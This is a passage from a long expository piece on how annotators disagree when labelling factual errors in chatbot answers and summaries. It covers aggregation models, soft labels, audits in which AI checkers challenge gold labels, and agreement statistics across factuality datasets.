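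In practice, nobody knows these rates in advance. The model estimates them from the annotators' answers by repeating a loop:

1. Give every claim a starting probability of being wrong, such as the share of annotators who flagged it.
2. Treat these probabilities as provisional truth and estimate the prevalence of errors and each annotator's rates. A claim with a probability of 0.79 counts as 0.79 of an error and 0.21 of a correct claim. An annotator's recall is the sum of the probabilities for the claims that person flagged, divided by the sum for all the claims that person labelled.
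3. Use the new rates to recalculate the probability for every claim, as in the example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

With more than two labels, each annotator has a table of rates showing, for each true label, how often they give each possible label. Depending on where it starts, the loop can settle on a reversed solution in which a flag means that a claim is correct. Starting from the votes normally prevents this.

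MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is similar to the Dawid-Skene model but simpler, with fewer parameters per annotator when there are more than two labels. It assumes that an annotator either knows the true label and gives it, or guesses according to a personal habit. An annotator's competence is the probability that they know the label. The annotators in the example would have a competence of 0.29 and would guess "no error" almost every time, which reproduces their recall of 0.3 and false-alarm rate of 0.01. Like the Dawid-Skene model, MACE estimates its parameters from the labels alone.

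Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used the MACE model to combine three crowdworkers' verdicts on whether a summary sentence agreed with its source. They also screened workers with a qualification test, which only 15% of applicants passed, and mixed in summaries with known answers to catch workers whose accuracy fell. The resulting rates of factual sentences correlated highly with those from professional annotators who judged whole summaries. This correlation supports using the labels to compare sets of summaries, but it is weaker evidence that any individual label is right.

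MACE also estimates how uncertain each item's label is. Thorne and colleagues used these estimates to discard the most uncertain 5% of their annotations. Researchers who value disagreement would want to look at those items most closely.

### What shared blind spots do to these models

The Dawid-Skene model and MACE both assume that annotators' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. Under this assumption, when a claim is wrong, an annotator is no more likely to miss the error if another annotator missed it. The assumption is doubtful for factual errors, since some are obvious and others require knowledge that a whole group may lack.

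Suppose that half of the errors in the example concern something none of the three annotators knows, so nobody flags them, and that each annotator finds 60% of the rest. Average recall is still 0.3. But the loop cannot detect an error that nobody flags, so it counts these claims as correct. It would estimate prevalence at about 0.1, half the true value of 0.2, and recall at about 0.6, twice the true value of 0.3.

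With only three annotators, we cannot tell from the labels that the assumption has failed. Three people can flag or pass a claim in eight combinations, and since the shares of these combinations add up to one, only seven can vary freely. The model also has seven unknowns (the prevalence and two rates for each annotator), so it can usually fit the data closely even when the annotators are not independent.

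Shared false beliefs cause the opposite problem. If two annotators flag a true claim because both believe the same myth, the model treats the second flag as independent evidence and estimates a probability near 1 that the claim is wrong. To detect either problem, researchers need information from outside the group, such as planted errors or a reviewer with different knowledge.

Both models also assume that every claim has one true label. If a claim has two fair readings, they treat the less common one as a mistake and lower the estimated reliability of the annotators who chose it. Plank therefore groups such methods with majority vote, as ways to resolve variation instead of learning from it.

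### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the distribution of the annotators' answers. In the Marie Curie example, two annotators accepted the claim that she shared the 1903 prize with her husband and one rejected it, so the claim's soft label is 0.67 "supported" and 0.33 "not supported".

Researchers can then score a system by how closely its own probabilities match that distribution. Suppose system A gives the claim a 0.9 probability of being supported, and system B gives it 0.6. Both are correct against the majority label, and A looks better because it is more confident. But B scores better on Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences for each label, so that lower is better and 0 is a perfect match. The distance for A is |0.9 − 0.67| + |0.1 − 0.33|, or about 0.47, and for B it is about 0.13.

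A measure for ordered labels should take the order into account. If every annotator chose "no error", a system that predicts "minor error" is closer than one that predicts "major error". Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Earlier work often used cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the human answers would be under the system's prediction. Its best possible value depends on how divided the annotators were, so a perfect match does not always score 0.

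A soft label is the share of annotators who gave an answer, while a Dawid-Skene probability is an estimate of how likely that answer is to be correct. When one annotator in three flags a claim, the soft label for "error" is 0.33, but in the worked example the probability that the claim is wrong is 0.79. Whenever annotators miss many errors, it would be a mistake to read the soft label as the probability that a claim is wrong.

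Soft labels from a few people are also imprecise. If 80% of a large population would accept a claim and 20% would reject it, three randomly chosen annotators would be unanimous about half the time, and in those cases the soft label would show no disagreement.

Since 2021, a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements, or LeWiDi, has tested systems on such data, little of which concerns factual labels. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes the second edition, which covered only subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and natural language inference. Systems had to predict either the distribution of answers or each annotator's answer.

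The inference task is the closest to checking faithfulness. The best system's average distance from the human distributions was 0.23, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that always predicted the most common distribution. It predicted individual annotators' labels with an error rate of 12%, compared with 34% for the baseline. These results show that the disagreement had a pattern that software could learn, so it was not pure noise. But the leading systems used explanations that annotators had written for their labels, and a new chatbot answer would not come with any. Every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether a system could predict how new annotators would disagree.

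### Do facts leave room for variation?

Whether a claim about a date or a dose is true does not depend on how many annotators mark it as wrong. Suppose a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug and only one of three annotators notices. The advice is wrong and dangerous, but a system scored against the soft label, here the share of annotators who marked an error, would score best by assigning a probability of only one third that the advice is wrong.

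Researchers who value disagreement still accept that some questions have a single correct answer. Plank accepts a single ground truth for questions on which people largely agree, such as the capital of Italy. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) place labelling tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. Counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document is at the objective end, where they treat a label that differs from the truth as noise to be removed. Identifying sexist language is at the subjective end, where they want to preserve disagreement.

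In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), which describes a hallucination detection competition, two annotators compared answers from 17 language models with verified answers and supporting evidence. Their Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. This high agreement seems to confirm that facts belong at the objective end, but the annotators received the right answers in advance, much as Niwa and colleagues' relabellers received the deciding passage, so the figures don't show how well people would have agreed on the truth without them.

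The reply to the objection is that a label depends on more than the fact. A company's founding date may be the year its founders started work or the year they registered it. A maximum dose may be right for adults and wrong for children. Annotators also have to decide how exact a claim must be, such as whether a document that gives a figure of 1,000.3 supports a claim of 1,000. In each case a more precise question would have one answer, but the claim as written does not specify which question to ask.

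Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tried to measure how common such cases are. They drew 1,749 items from 14 collections used to test automatic fact-checkers. Each item pairs a statement with a document and has a label for whether the document supports it. Four language models labelled every item, and three LLM judges examined their reasoning wherever a model's label differed from the human one. The researchers then inspected the 344 items that still had a plausible case against the human label. They concluded that 117 items (6.7% of the full set) were mislabelled and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous.

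| Source of ambiguity | Share of the 159 ambiguous items |
|---|---|
| The document is incomplete or indirect | 38% |
| The wording allows several readings | 30% |
| The verdict depends on outside knowledge | 20% |
| The verdict depends on numerical precision | 10% |
| Other | 3% |

The true shares are probably higher, because nobody inspected items on which all the models agreed with the human label, and the team had already used a language model to remove statements that were unclear on their own. That filter and another for trivial items had removed almost half of the original material.

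Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items changed which systems ranked highest. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth of nine. It had scored highest on the ambiguous items when judged by their original labels, so part of its advantage came from matching those labels on questions that Seo and colleagues considered open.

The objection is correct for facts, so a vote should not decide whether a dose is safe, but the reply is correct for many of the labels that researchers actually collect. Researchers should therefore investigate when annotators disagree about a factual claim.

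### Telling noise from ambiguity

A practical test is to change the conditions and see whether the disagreement shrinks. People often notice their own slips when they return to their work later. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used this idea on 500 inference items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Four annotators labelled each item and wrote a reason for every label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons for each item, including their own, without being told who had written them.

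For one item, annotators judged whether newspaper inserts can cost as much as $5, given a text that put the price as low as 5 or 6 cents. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text mentioned cents, not dollars. On review, the annotator rejected that reason, presumably because a low minimum price does not rule out a high maximum. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it later rejected their own reasons for it.

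| Labels kept | Krippendorff's alpha | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those an original author still accepted | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those most other annotators accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Some of the disagreement was therefore error by the annotators' own standards, and some remained after review. The last row gives weaker evidence than the second, because removing labels that most colleagues reject is bound to raise agreement.

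Disagreement that persists over time is not necessarily legitimate, because one annotator may be consistently wrong. Chew and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that a lack of vitamin D can increase the risk of fractures. When asked twice, an annotator with medical knowledge labels the claim true both times, and one without such knowledge labels it false both times.

The same authors propose a statistical version of the test that separates variation between items from variation between people. If a few items confuse everyone, a single truth is plausible. If particular annotators or pairs of annotators consistently differ, they may be applying different standards. In the data from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, departures from the consensus label varied mainly by item, while annotators' rejections of their own earlier labels varied mainly by person. The method can show where disagreement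 comes from, but the vitamin D example shows why it cannot determine who is right.

More evidence can show why annotators disagree. If one annotator changes a label after reading a medical guideline, the disagreement came from missing knowledge. Cecil and Freedman used their reviewers to find out whether first-pass annotators had missed information, chosen the wrong label or genuinely disagreed. Besides medical experts, they recruited fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence for their verdicts.

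Evidence does not settle every disagreement. All three annotators in the Curie example could read that Becquerel received half of the 1903 prize and still differ on whether "shared with her husband" leaves him out. Rewriting the claim to say that the Curies together received half of the prize would end the dispute, so the wording is its cause.

Discussion is a less reliable test, because people may give way to a confident colleague or adopt a rule that has little to do with the truth. Kraus and Kroll describe how researchers who classified violence on television pursued high agreement so strictly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as a crime series. Discussion can still reveal disagreements that nobody had noticed. Seo and colleagues found 106 items on which two annotators gave opposite verdicts while both said that nothing was debatable. Asking annotators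 whether a claim is ambiguous is therefore not enough, and the team reviewed these items again before classifying them.

All of these tests require more than one label per claim and a way to report the result to the people who use the data. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes a set of 900 chatbot answers in which one annotator's labels serve as the reference for every score. Other labels were available to measure agreement, but the main experiments do not use consensus or adjudicated labels. When annotators disagreed on an answer, a detector counts as right only if it matches the primary annotator, whatever the reason for the disagreement.

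## The view that labels should stay open to challenge, including by models

Researchers who hold this view let even the model being tested challenge a gold label, and a reviewer decides whether to change it. Researchers usually count every disagreement between an error detector and the gold label as the detector's mistake, which is reasonable while annotators are much more accurate than software. But once models check facts about as well as annotators do, many of the models' apparent mistakes are mistakes in the labels.

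### How wrong labels distort a score

Suppose that every claim is either right or wrong, that 90% of the gold labels are correct, and that an automatic checker is correct on 95% of claims. Suppose also that the labels and the checker make their mistakes independently. With only two possible labels, the checker matches the gold label when both are correct or both are mistaken:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86

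The checker's measured score is 86%, nine points below its true accuracy. It differs from the label on the other 14% of claims, made up of 9.5% where the label is wrong and 4.5% where the checker is wrong. About two-thirds of the differences are therefore label mistakes.

| Checker's true accuracy | Measured score | Differences in which the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% |
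| 95% | 86% | 68% |
| 99% | 89% | 92% |

Checkers and annotators seldom make mistakes independently. A checker trained on the annotators' labels may learn to make the same mistakes. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a checker that copied the annotators perfectly would score 100% but be right only 90% of the time. Wrong labels can therefore lower scores and also put a less accurate checker ahead of a more accurate one.

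Real labels can be less accurate than 90%. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 annotators to check chatbot answers, sentence by sentence, against source documents that were often long. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were about 77% accurate, and labels on which two annotators agreed were 89% accurate. The team then collected up to six labels per sentence. The checker that is 95% accurate would score about 74% against labels that are 77% correct. This estimate is rough because the annotators chose among four labels, and some of their mistakes would disappear if there were only two.

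### Who is right when a model and an annotator differ

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), in which a language model splits an answer into single facts, searches Google for each one and decides whether the results support it. The researchers compared its verdicts with FActScore's human labels on about 16,000 facts. According to VentureBeat, SAFE matched the labels on 72% of the facts and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. It also cost about 20 times less than human labelling, or roughly 20 cents per response compared with about $4 per biography.

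If the sample was typical, and both sides were right wherever they agreed, SAFE was correct on about 93% of the facts and the annotators on at most 79%. The researchers called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of such claims, replied that the word might only mean better than an underpaid crowdworker. That description does not fit the screened FActScore freelancers well. A stronger reason for caution is that the annotators had to rely on Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web, so some labels judged wrong in the comparison were correct under the annotators' rules.

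Developers have since used the same kind of comparison to justify replacing annotators. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a model with web access that marks errors in chatbot answers. People who checked the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the model tended to identify more errors correctly than the people had. On this basis, OpenAI used the model to report that gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower hallucination rate than its predecessor, o3. OpenAI does not say how many disagreements it inspected or how often the model was right, so readers cannot judge the size of the model's advantage.

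In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes leaving an AI agent to check 82 photos from social media overnight. Caulfield expects that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process. This is one practitioner's judgment of a self-built tool, without a measured error rate, and Caulfield says the results still need human validation.

### Audits of existing labels

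Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked for wrong labels in four data sets that test factual consistency, taking 160 examples from each. Four language models labelled every example under four differently worded prompts, and the team averaged their probabilities. Where the models' combined label differed from the original, two of the researchers relabelled the example separately, without seeing either label, and then discussed their disagreements.

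| Data set | Models differ from the label | Label wrong | Label wrong, as a share of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39% | 17% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34% | 21% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 18% | 8% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 23% | 6% | 28% |

Maynez and colleagues collected the summaries in MNBM. In BEGIN, one source text describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's nominee for president in 2016, and the original annotators rejected the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016."

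The percentages imply that the label was wrong in 84 of 182 disagreements, or 46%. The models of the time were therefore wrong slightly more often than the annotators, so replacing the labels with the models' predictions would have made the data worse. The models' confidence helped to identify the wrong labels. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they contradicted were wrong. The new labels also involved difficult judgements, since the two researchers agreed on only 76% of the examples before discussion (kappa 0.49).

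In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar audit on two collections of news summaries, using the newer models GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the smaller collection, QAGS-C, at least one model's judgment differed from the label on 41 of 235 summaries. Two of the researchers reviewed these and changed 22 labels, about 9% of the collection. Measured against the revised labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 86% to 90% and Gemini's from 88% to 96%. In the larger collection, SummEval, judgments and labels differed on 242 summaries. The researchers reviewed only the first 100 of these and changed 78 labels.

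These reviewers saw the original label and each model's verdict, with its reasons and the exact words it objected to. They accepted 43 of the 44 challenges in which both models reported an error where the label had none, and 27 of the 40 in which both models found no error where the label had one. The original annotators may have overlooked many errors, as Cecil and Freedman's first-pass annotators did in medical answers. The reviewers may also have found it hard to reject a challenge that quoted a phrase and gave a reason. A blind review like that of Nahum and colleagues would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

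Many challenges reveal an ambiguous claim rather than a wrong label. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, ambiguous items outnumbered mislabelled ones, and the models were wrong in only 68 of the 344 contested cases.

Labels by specialists have also been challenged. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran their own automatic checker on ExpertQA, whose labels come from experts in each subject. The checker's verdicts differed from 90 of 200 labels. Fourteen of the disputed sentences were not factual claims. Experts relabelled 30 of the others without seeing the original label or the checker's verdict, and agreed with the checker on 28. The experts were allowed to use language models as tools, which may have favoured the checker.

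The same team's audit of SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, was less one-sided. The checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the abstract the label was based on did not justify it. For the other 17, experts compared the checker's rationale with the label's without knowing which was which. They preferred the checker's in four cases and the label's in six, and could not decide on seven. Huang and colleagues extrapolate from this that the checker's accuracy is 94.7%, up from 84.6%. Their estimate treats the checker as correct in all 12 cases with unjustified labels, although a poorly justified label can still be correct. Adding only the four cases in which experts preferred the checker's rationale gives 87%.

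One of these disputes shows how a correct label can go out of date. SciFact marks as true a claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study supported the claim, but later research with longer follow-up reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

### What corrections do to scores and rankings

On the labels that Nahum and colleagues corrected, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% and PaLM 2's from 71% to 81%. The accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model that they had trained on other labels from the same data sets, fell from 76% to 73%. In a ranking of nine models by how well their scores separated consistent from inconsistent texts, DeBERTa-v3 dropped from second to eighth, while GPT-4 rose from third to first. These results would be expected if the small model had learned the annotators'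 mistakes along with the task.

Rankings do not always change this much. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image-recognition tests, reports that accepting corrected answers alongside the original ones raised the score of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5% on one test. The old and new rankings were still similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90. Corrections seem most likely to reorder systems when some systems have learned from the faulty labels or when scores are close together.

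Corrections can also lower scores. *RePOPE* (2025) relabels a test of whether models report objects that are absent from an image. On one part of the test, the number of false alarms almost doubled for most models. The old labels had wrongly listed some objects as present, and models that also reported them had received credit. An audit limited to disagreements between models and labels could not have found these cases, because the two agreed.

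### DeepFact and audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues designed a benchmark whose labels stay open to revision, which goes further than correcting a finished data set. It concerns deep research reports, which are long surveys that AI agents write after searching the literature on a topic. A report may contain hundreds of claims, and checking a single one can take hours.

The annotators were PhD students in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health. Each proposed six research questions in an area where they had published as first author. Three AI systems wrote reports on these questions, and each student picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers selected about 40 sentences per report, favouring sentences that were central to the argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. The students labelled each sentence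 "supported", "inconclusive" or "contradictory".

To measure accuracy, the team hid claims with known answers among the others, 143 of them in the test data. They made 120 of these by introducing an error into a real sentence. In one, "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" became one in every 300, and in another they swapped the findings of two cited papers. The other 23 were narrow statements they had confirmed against the cited source. The students knew there were hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them. Working alone, they labelled 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly.

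The team then applied a procedure it calls audit-then-score:

1. A challenger, which is an automatic checker, gives a verdict on every claim.
2. Where the verdict differs from the current label, the challenger supplies its evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor compares this rationale with the one behind the current label and changes the label if the new rationale is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the researchers score the challenger against that version.

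The students acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger challenger each time. The researchers warned them that both the agents' verdicts and their own earlier labels contained mistakes, but did not tell them how good the agents were.

| Round | Challenger | Correct on known-answer claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
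| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The whole benchmark, 944 claims from 20 reports, took experts over 400 hours, or at least 25 minutes a claim. Most of that time went into the first labels. Later audits took less time because fewer claims remained in dispute and the students already knew the material.

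Huang and colleagues also traced who corrected whom. Their percentages match the results of the first audit and correspond to these numbers of known-answer claims:

| Expert before the audit | Agent | Expert after the audit | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |
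| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8% |

The agent alone was right on 73% of the claims. The audited labels were right on 80%, which was also better than the experts' first labels. Experts accepted the agent's correction in 32 of the 40 cases where they had been wrong and the agent was right. This is the best evidence in the study that people can be better at judging a dispute than at finding errors unaided.

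### What the 60.8% measures

The known-answer claims are a poor sample of ordinary claims, because 84% of them contain a planted error. An annotator who labelled every claim "unsupported" without reading it would score 84%, higher than the experts scored alone or after the first audit.

The experts at first labeled 56 of the 143 claims incorrectly, an accuracy of 60.8%. At most 23 of these mistakes were true claims that they rejected, so they missed at least 33 planted errors. They caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many true claims they rejected. The 60.8% therefore mainly reflects missed errors and does not mean that four in ten expert labels are wrong in general. Among the test claims that the researchers had not altered, 27% were unsupported. An annotator who missed 40% of those but never rejected a supported claim would label 89% of the unaltered claims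 correctly.

After three audits, the experts did miss fewer errors. They labelled 130 claims correctly, so they must have caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors, or 89%. The effect on true claims is unknown, because the 13 remaining mistakes could all be rejections of true claims, which would be more than half of the 23 in the set. Experts could also have improved just by becoming more suspicious, since five in six claims were wrong. A set with equal numbers of true and altered claims would have shown whether their judgement had improved or they had only become more suspicious.

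Repeated reading could also explain some of the gain, since the students returned to the same reports in every round. In the first audit, however, they corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the agent had gotten wrong. This suggests that rereading alone helped little, although the students had less reason to reopen a claim when the agent agreed with them.

### Models that help write their own test

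A model has an advantage when it is scored on labels that it helped to change. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 scored 83.4% on the final benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best rival system. But DeepFact-Eval had been the challenger in two of the three audits, while the rival was never used to challenge labels. The known-answer claims allow a fairer comparison because audits cannot change their answers. No rival beat DeepFact-Eval on those claims, so its lead is probably real, but the 14-point gap may overstate it.

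In the audit by Atasoy and colleagues, if the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the final label was the majority of five votes: the original label, the two models' verdicts and the two reviewers' labels. If both models opposed the original label in such a case, their verdict prevailed three to two, and the models were then scored as correct.

Using a different model as the judge helps less than it might seem to, because models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and also between models that were individually accurate. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the average correlation between the errors of ten LLM judges was 0.21. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the number of independent judges to which they are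 equivalent:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one system looked significantly better than the other only when they ignored the correlation between judges' errors.

### Persuasion by a wrong rationale

Auditors see an argument as well as a verdict, and a fluent but wrong argument can mislead them. In the first DeepFact audit, the agent was wrong on 23 known-answer claims that the expert had originally labelled correctly. The expert accepted the agent's wrong verdict on four of them (17%), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 39%. The overall share of 2.8% makes the risk look smaller because it includes claims on which the expert could not have been misled.

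The form of an AI's argument affects how much it helps human checkers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowdworkers to check sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot with various kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The key comparison used 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence. When the AI's verdict was right, seeing only its search results and selected quotations raised the workers' accuracy from 71% to 79%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64% with this evidence and 62% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

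Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were about 85% accurate when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted workers when it was wrong. In a later experiment with more practised workers, the evidence no longer helped, and the full display, including the AI's confidence, reduced accuracy overall. Advice that helps novices may therefore make experienced annotators less accurate.

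Evidence can mislead too. *Show me the evidence* (2026) warns that selective quotation could be highly persuasive, although its crowdworkers did not rely more on wrong advice when an explanation drew on specific passages. An auditor who reads only the passages the challenger chose may miss the page that contradicts them.

### Errors that both sides miss

Most audits re-examine only disagreements and assume the label is right wherever the model agrees with it. Even if the audit resolves every disagreement correctly, the model's new score will be too high by the share of claims on which both the label and the model are wrong. In the opening example this share is 0.5%, so the checker would score 95.5% instead of its true 95%. If half of the checker's mistakes fell on claims that were also mislabelled, the share would be 2.5% and the checker would score 97.5%.

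The DeepFact counts show that the effect can be large. With each label counted as simply right or wrong, the agent in the first audit was correct on 73% of the known-answer claims. It would have scored 56% against the experts' original labels. It would have scored 81% against the audited labels, because it would have gained credit for the 16 errors it shared with the experts and the four it had misled them into accepting. The audited score would have been too high, but closer to the true 73% than the original score.

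This problem also limits how useful models are for finding label errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the model judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. Low disagreement between models and a benchmark's labels is therefore weak evidence that the labels are correct.

### Safeguards

Several safeguards address circularity. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models they used to find label errors from their comparison of fact-checkers. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but not errors that related models share. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a benchmark labelled by two models from different families. One of the researchers then labelled 50 items without seeing the tested models' predictions, and matched 47 of the gold labels. A check of this size can rule out widespread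 mistakes, but not a label error rate of 10%.

Reviewers can guard against persuasion by judging the claim before they see any verdict, as Nahum and colleagues' reviewers did. If reviewers need to see the arguments, researchers can hide who produced each one. Jain and colleagues instead limited the cases in which people had to depend on the AI's help. They accepted the AI's label when its confidence was high and used the majority label from evidence-assisted workers for the rest. This combination was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The team measured both figures against labels from human raters it considered high-quality.

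Huang and colleagues rely on known-answer claims to detect errors that both sides miss. They plan to keep using these claims to detect any decline in the labels as AI auditors take over most updates. The claims reveal only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, so people also need to recheck a random sample of the undisputed labels. *RePOPE* shows the value of checking labels that nobody has contested.

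Reviewers also make mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes two corrected versions of a mathematics test that shared 100 questions and still differed slightly. Huang and colleagues tried a stricter rule, changing a label only if a human auditor and an AI auditor both agreed. The rule raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second round but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, because it blocked good corrections along with bad ones.

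Changing labels also makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. Huang and colleagues therefore number each version, keep a public record of revisions, and want every result to be reported with the version used. Researchers comparing systems over time should use one fixed version or rescore the stored outputs of older systems. Huang and colleagues also plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts, in case the labels have shifted towards the tendencies of the models that challenged them.

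## How far annotators agree on errors in summaries and dialogue

If readers know what the annotators had to label, published agreement figures can help show whether annotators disagree because they are careless or because careful people also disagree on the task.

### The measurements

Three of the data sets consist of news summaries. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators mark hallucinated words in summaries from XSum, the collection of BBC articles. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), three crowdworkers judged each of 4,942 summary sentences and chose an error type for those they rejected. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022), which used a data set called DeFacto, crowdworkers judged whether one-sentence summaries contained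 extrinsic errors (information absent from the article) or intrinsic errors (information that distorts it). Three people labelled 100 of these summaries.

Two data sets involve dialogue. For *TOFUEVAL*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) hired professional linguistic annotators to check summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) gave a chatbot arguments for and against a position, such as legal abortion, and it had to present them all without adding any. Annotators checked 274 responses for added or omitted arguments.

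For *GENAUDIT*, Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024) had two proofreaders correct summaries of news articles, medical conversations and Reddit posts. The most recent study, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), concerns factuality rather than faithfulness. Two of the researchers judged whether evidence supported 300 claims from language models' answers to open-ended prompts.

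| Study | Unit | Labels | Annotators per item | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Word in a news summary | Faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic | Three, trained | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Sentence in a news summary | Factual or not | Three crowdworkers | 0.58 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Sentence that all three rejected | Eight error types | Three crowdworkers | 0.39 |
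| Liu and colleagues (DeFacto) | Whole news summary | Extrinsic error or none | Three crowdworkers | 0.56 |
| Liu and colleagues (DeFacto) | Whole news summary | Intrinsic error or none | Three crowdworkers | 0.19 |
| Tang and colleagues (TofuEval) | Sentence in a dialogue summary | Consistent or not | Two professional linguistic annotators | 0.42 for interviews, 0.34 for meetings |
| Krishna and colleagues (GenAudit) | Word in a summary | Changed or unchanged | Two proofreaders | 0.63 |
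| Chang and colleagues | Chatbot response | Added argument or none | Five hired annotators | 0.60 |
| Amatya and colleagues | Claim in a model's answer | Supported or not | Two researchers | 0.50 |

Carelessness probably does not explain much of this disagreement. The professionals in TofuEval agreed less than FRANK's crowdworkers, even though they had a practice session and several pilot rounds with individual feedback. The two researchers had every reason to take care over claims for their own study, yet their agreement was only 0.50. Even FRANK's crowdworkers had to score over 85% on a test, and the team kept checking them with planted errors.

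### Invented and distorted content

DeFacto has the widest gap within a single study, with an alpha of 0.56 for extrinsic errors and 0.19 for intrinsic errors. This is partly because intrinsic errors were rarer (22% of summaries, compared with 59% for extrinsic ones), and rarity lowers alpha.

The size of this effect can be estimated by assuming that the 100 triple-labelled summaries had the same mix of errors as the full data set. An alpha of 0.56 then means that pairs of annotators disagreed about extrinsic errors on roughly 22% of summaries, and an alpha of 0.19 means that they disagreed about intrinsic errors on roughly 28%. If they had disagreed equally often about both, alpha for intrinsic errors would have been about 0.37. Rarity therefore accounts for about half of the gap between the two alphas, and more frequent disagreement about intrinsic errors accounts for the rest. On the same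 assumption, a second annotator confirmed a reported extrinsic error about 82% of the time and a reported intrinsic error about 37% of the time.

The XSum labels also suggest that annotators agree less on intrinsic errors than on extrinsic ones. The three annotators marked 2,538 intrinsic spans in total, and in about 405 summaries all three marked the same word as intrinsic. That is 6.3 spans for each summary with a unanimous mark, compared with 4.6 for extrinsic spans. The ratio would have been 3 if all three had marked the same single span in each summary. The comparison is rough because some summaries contain several spans.

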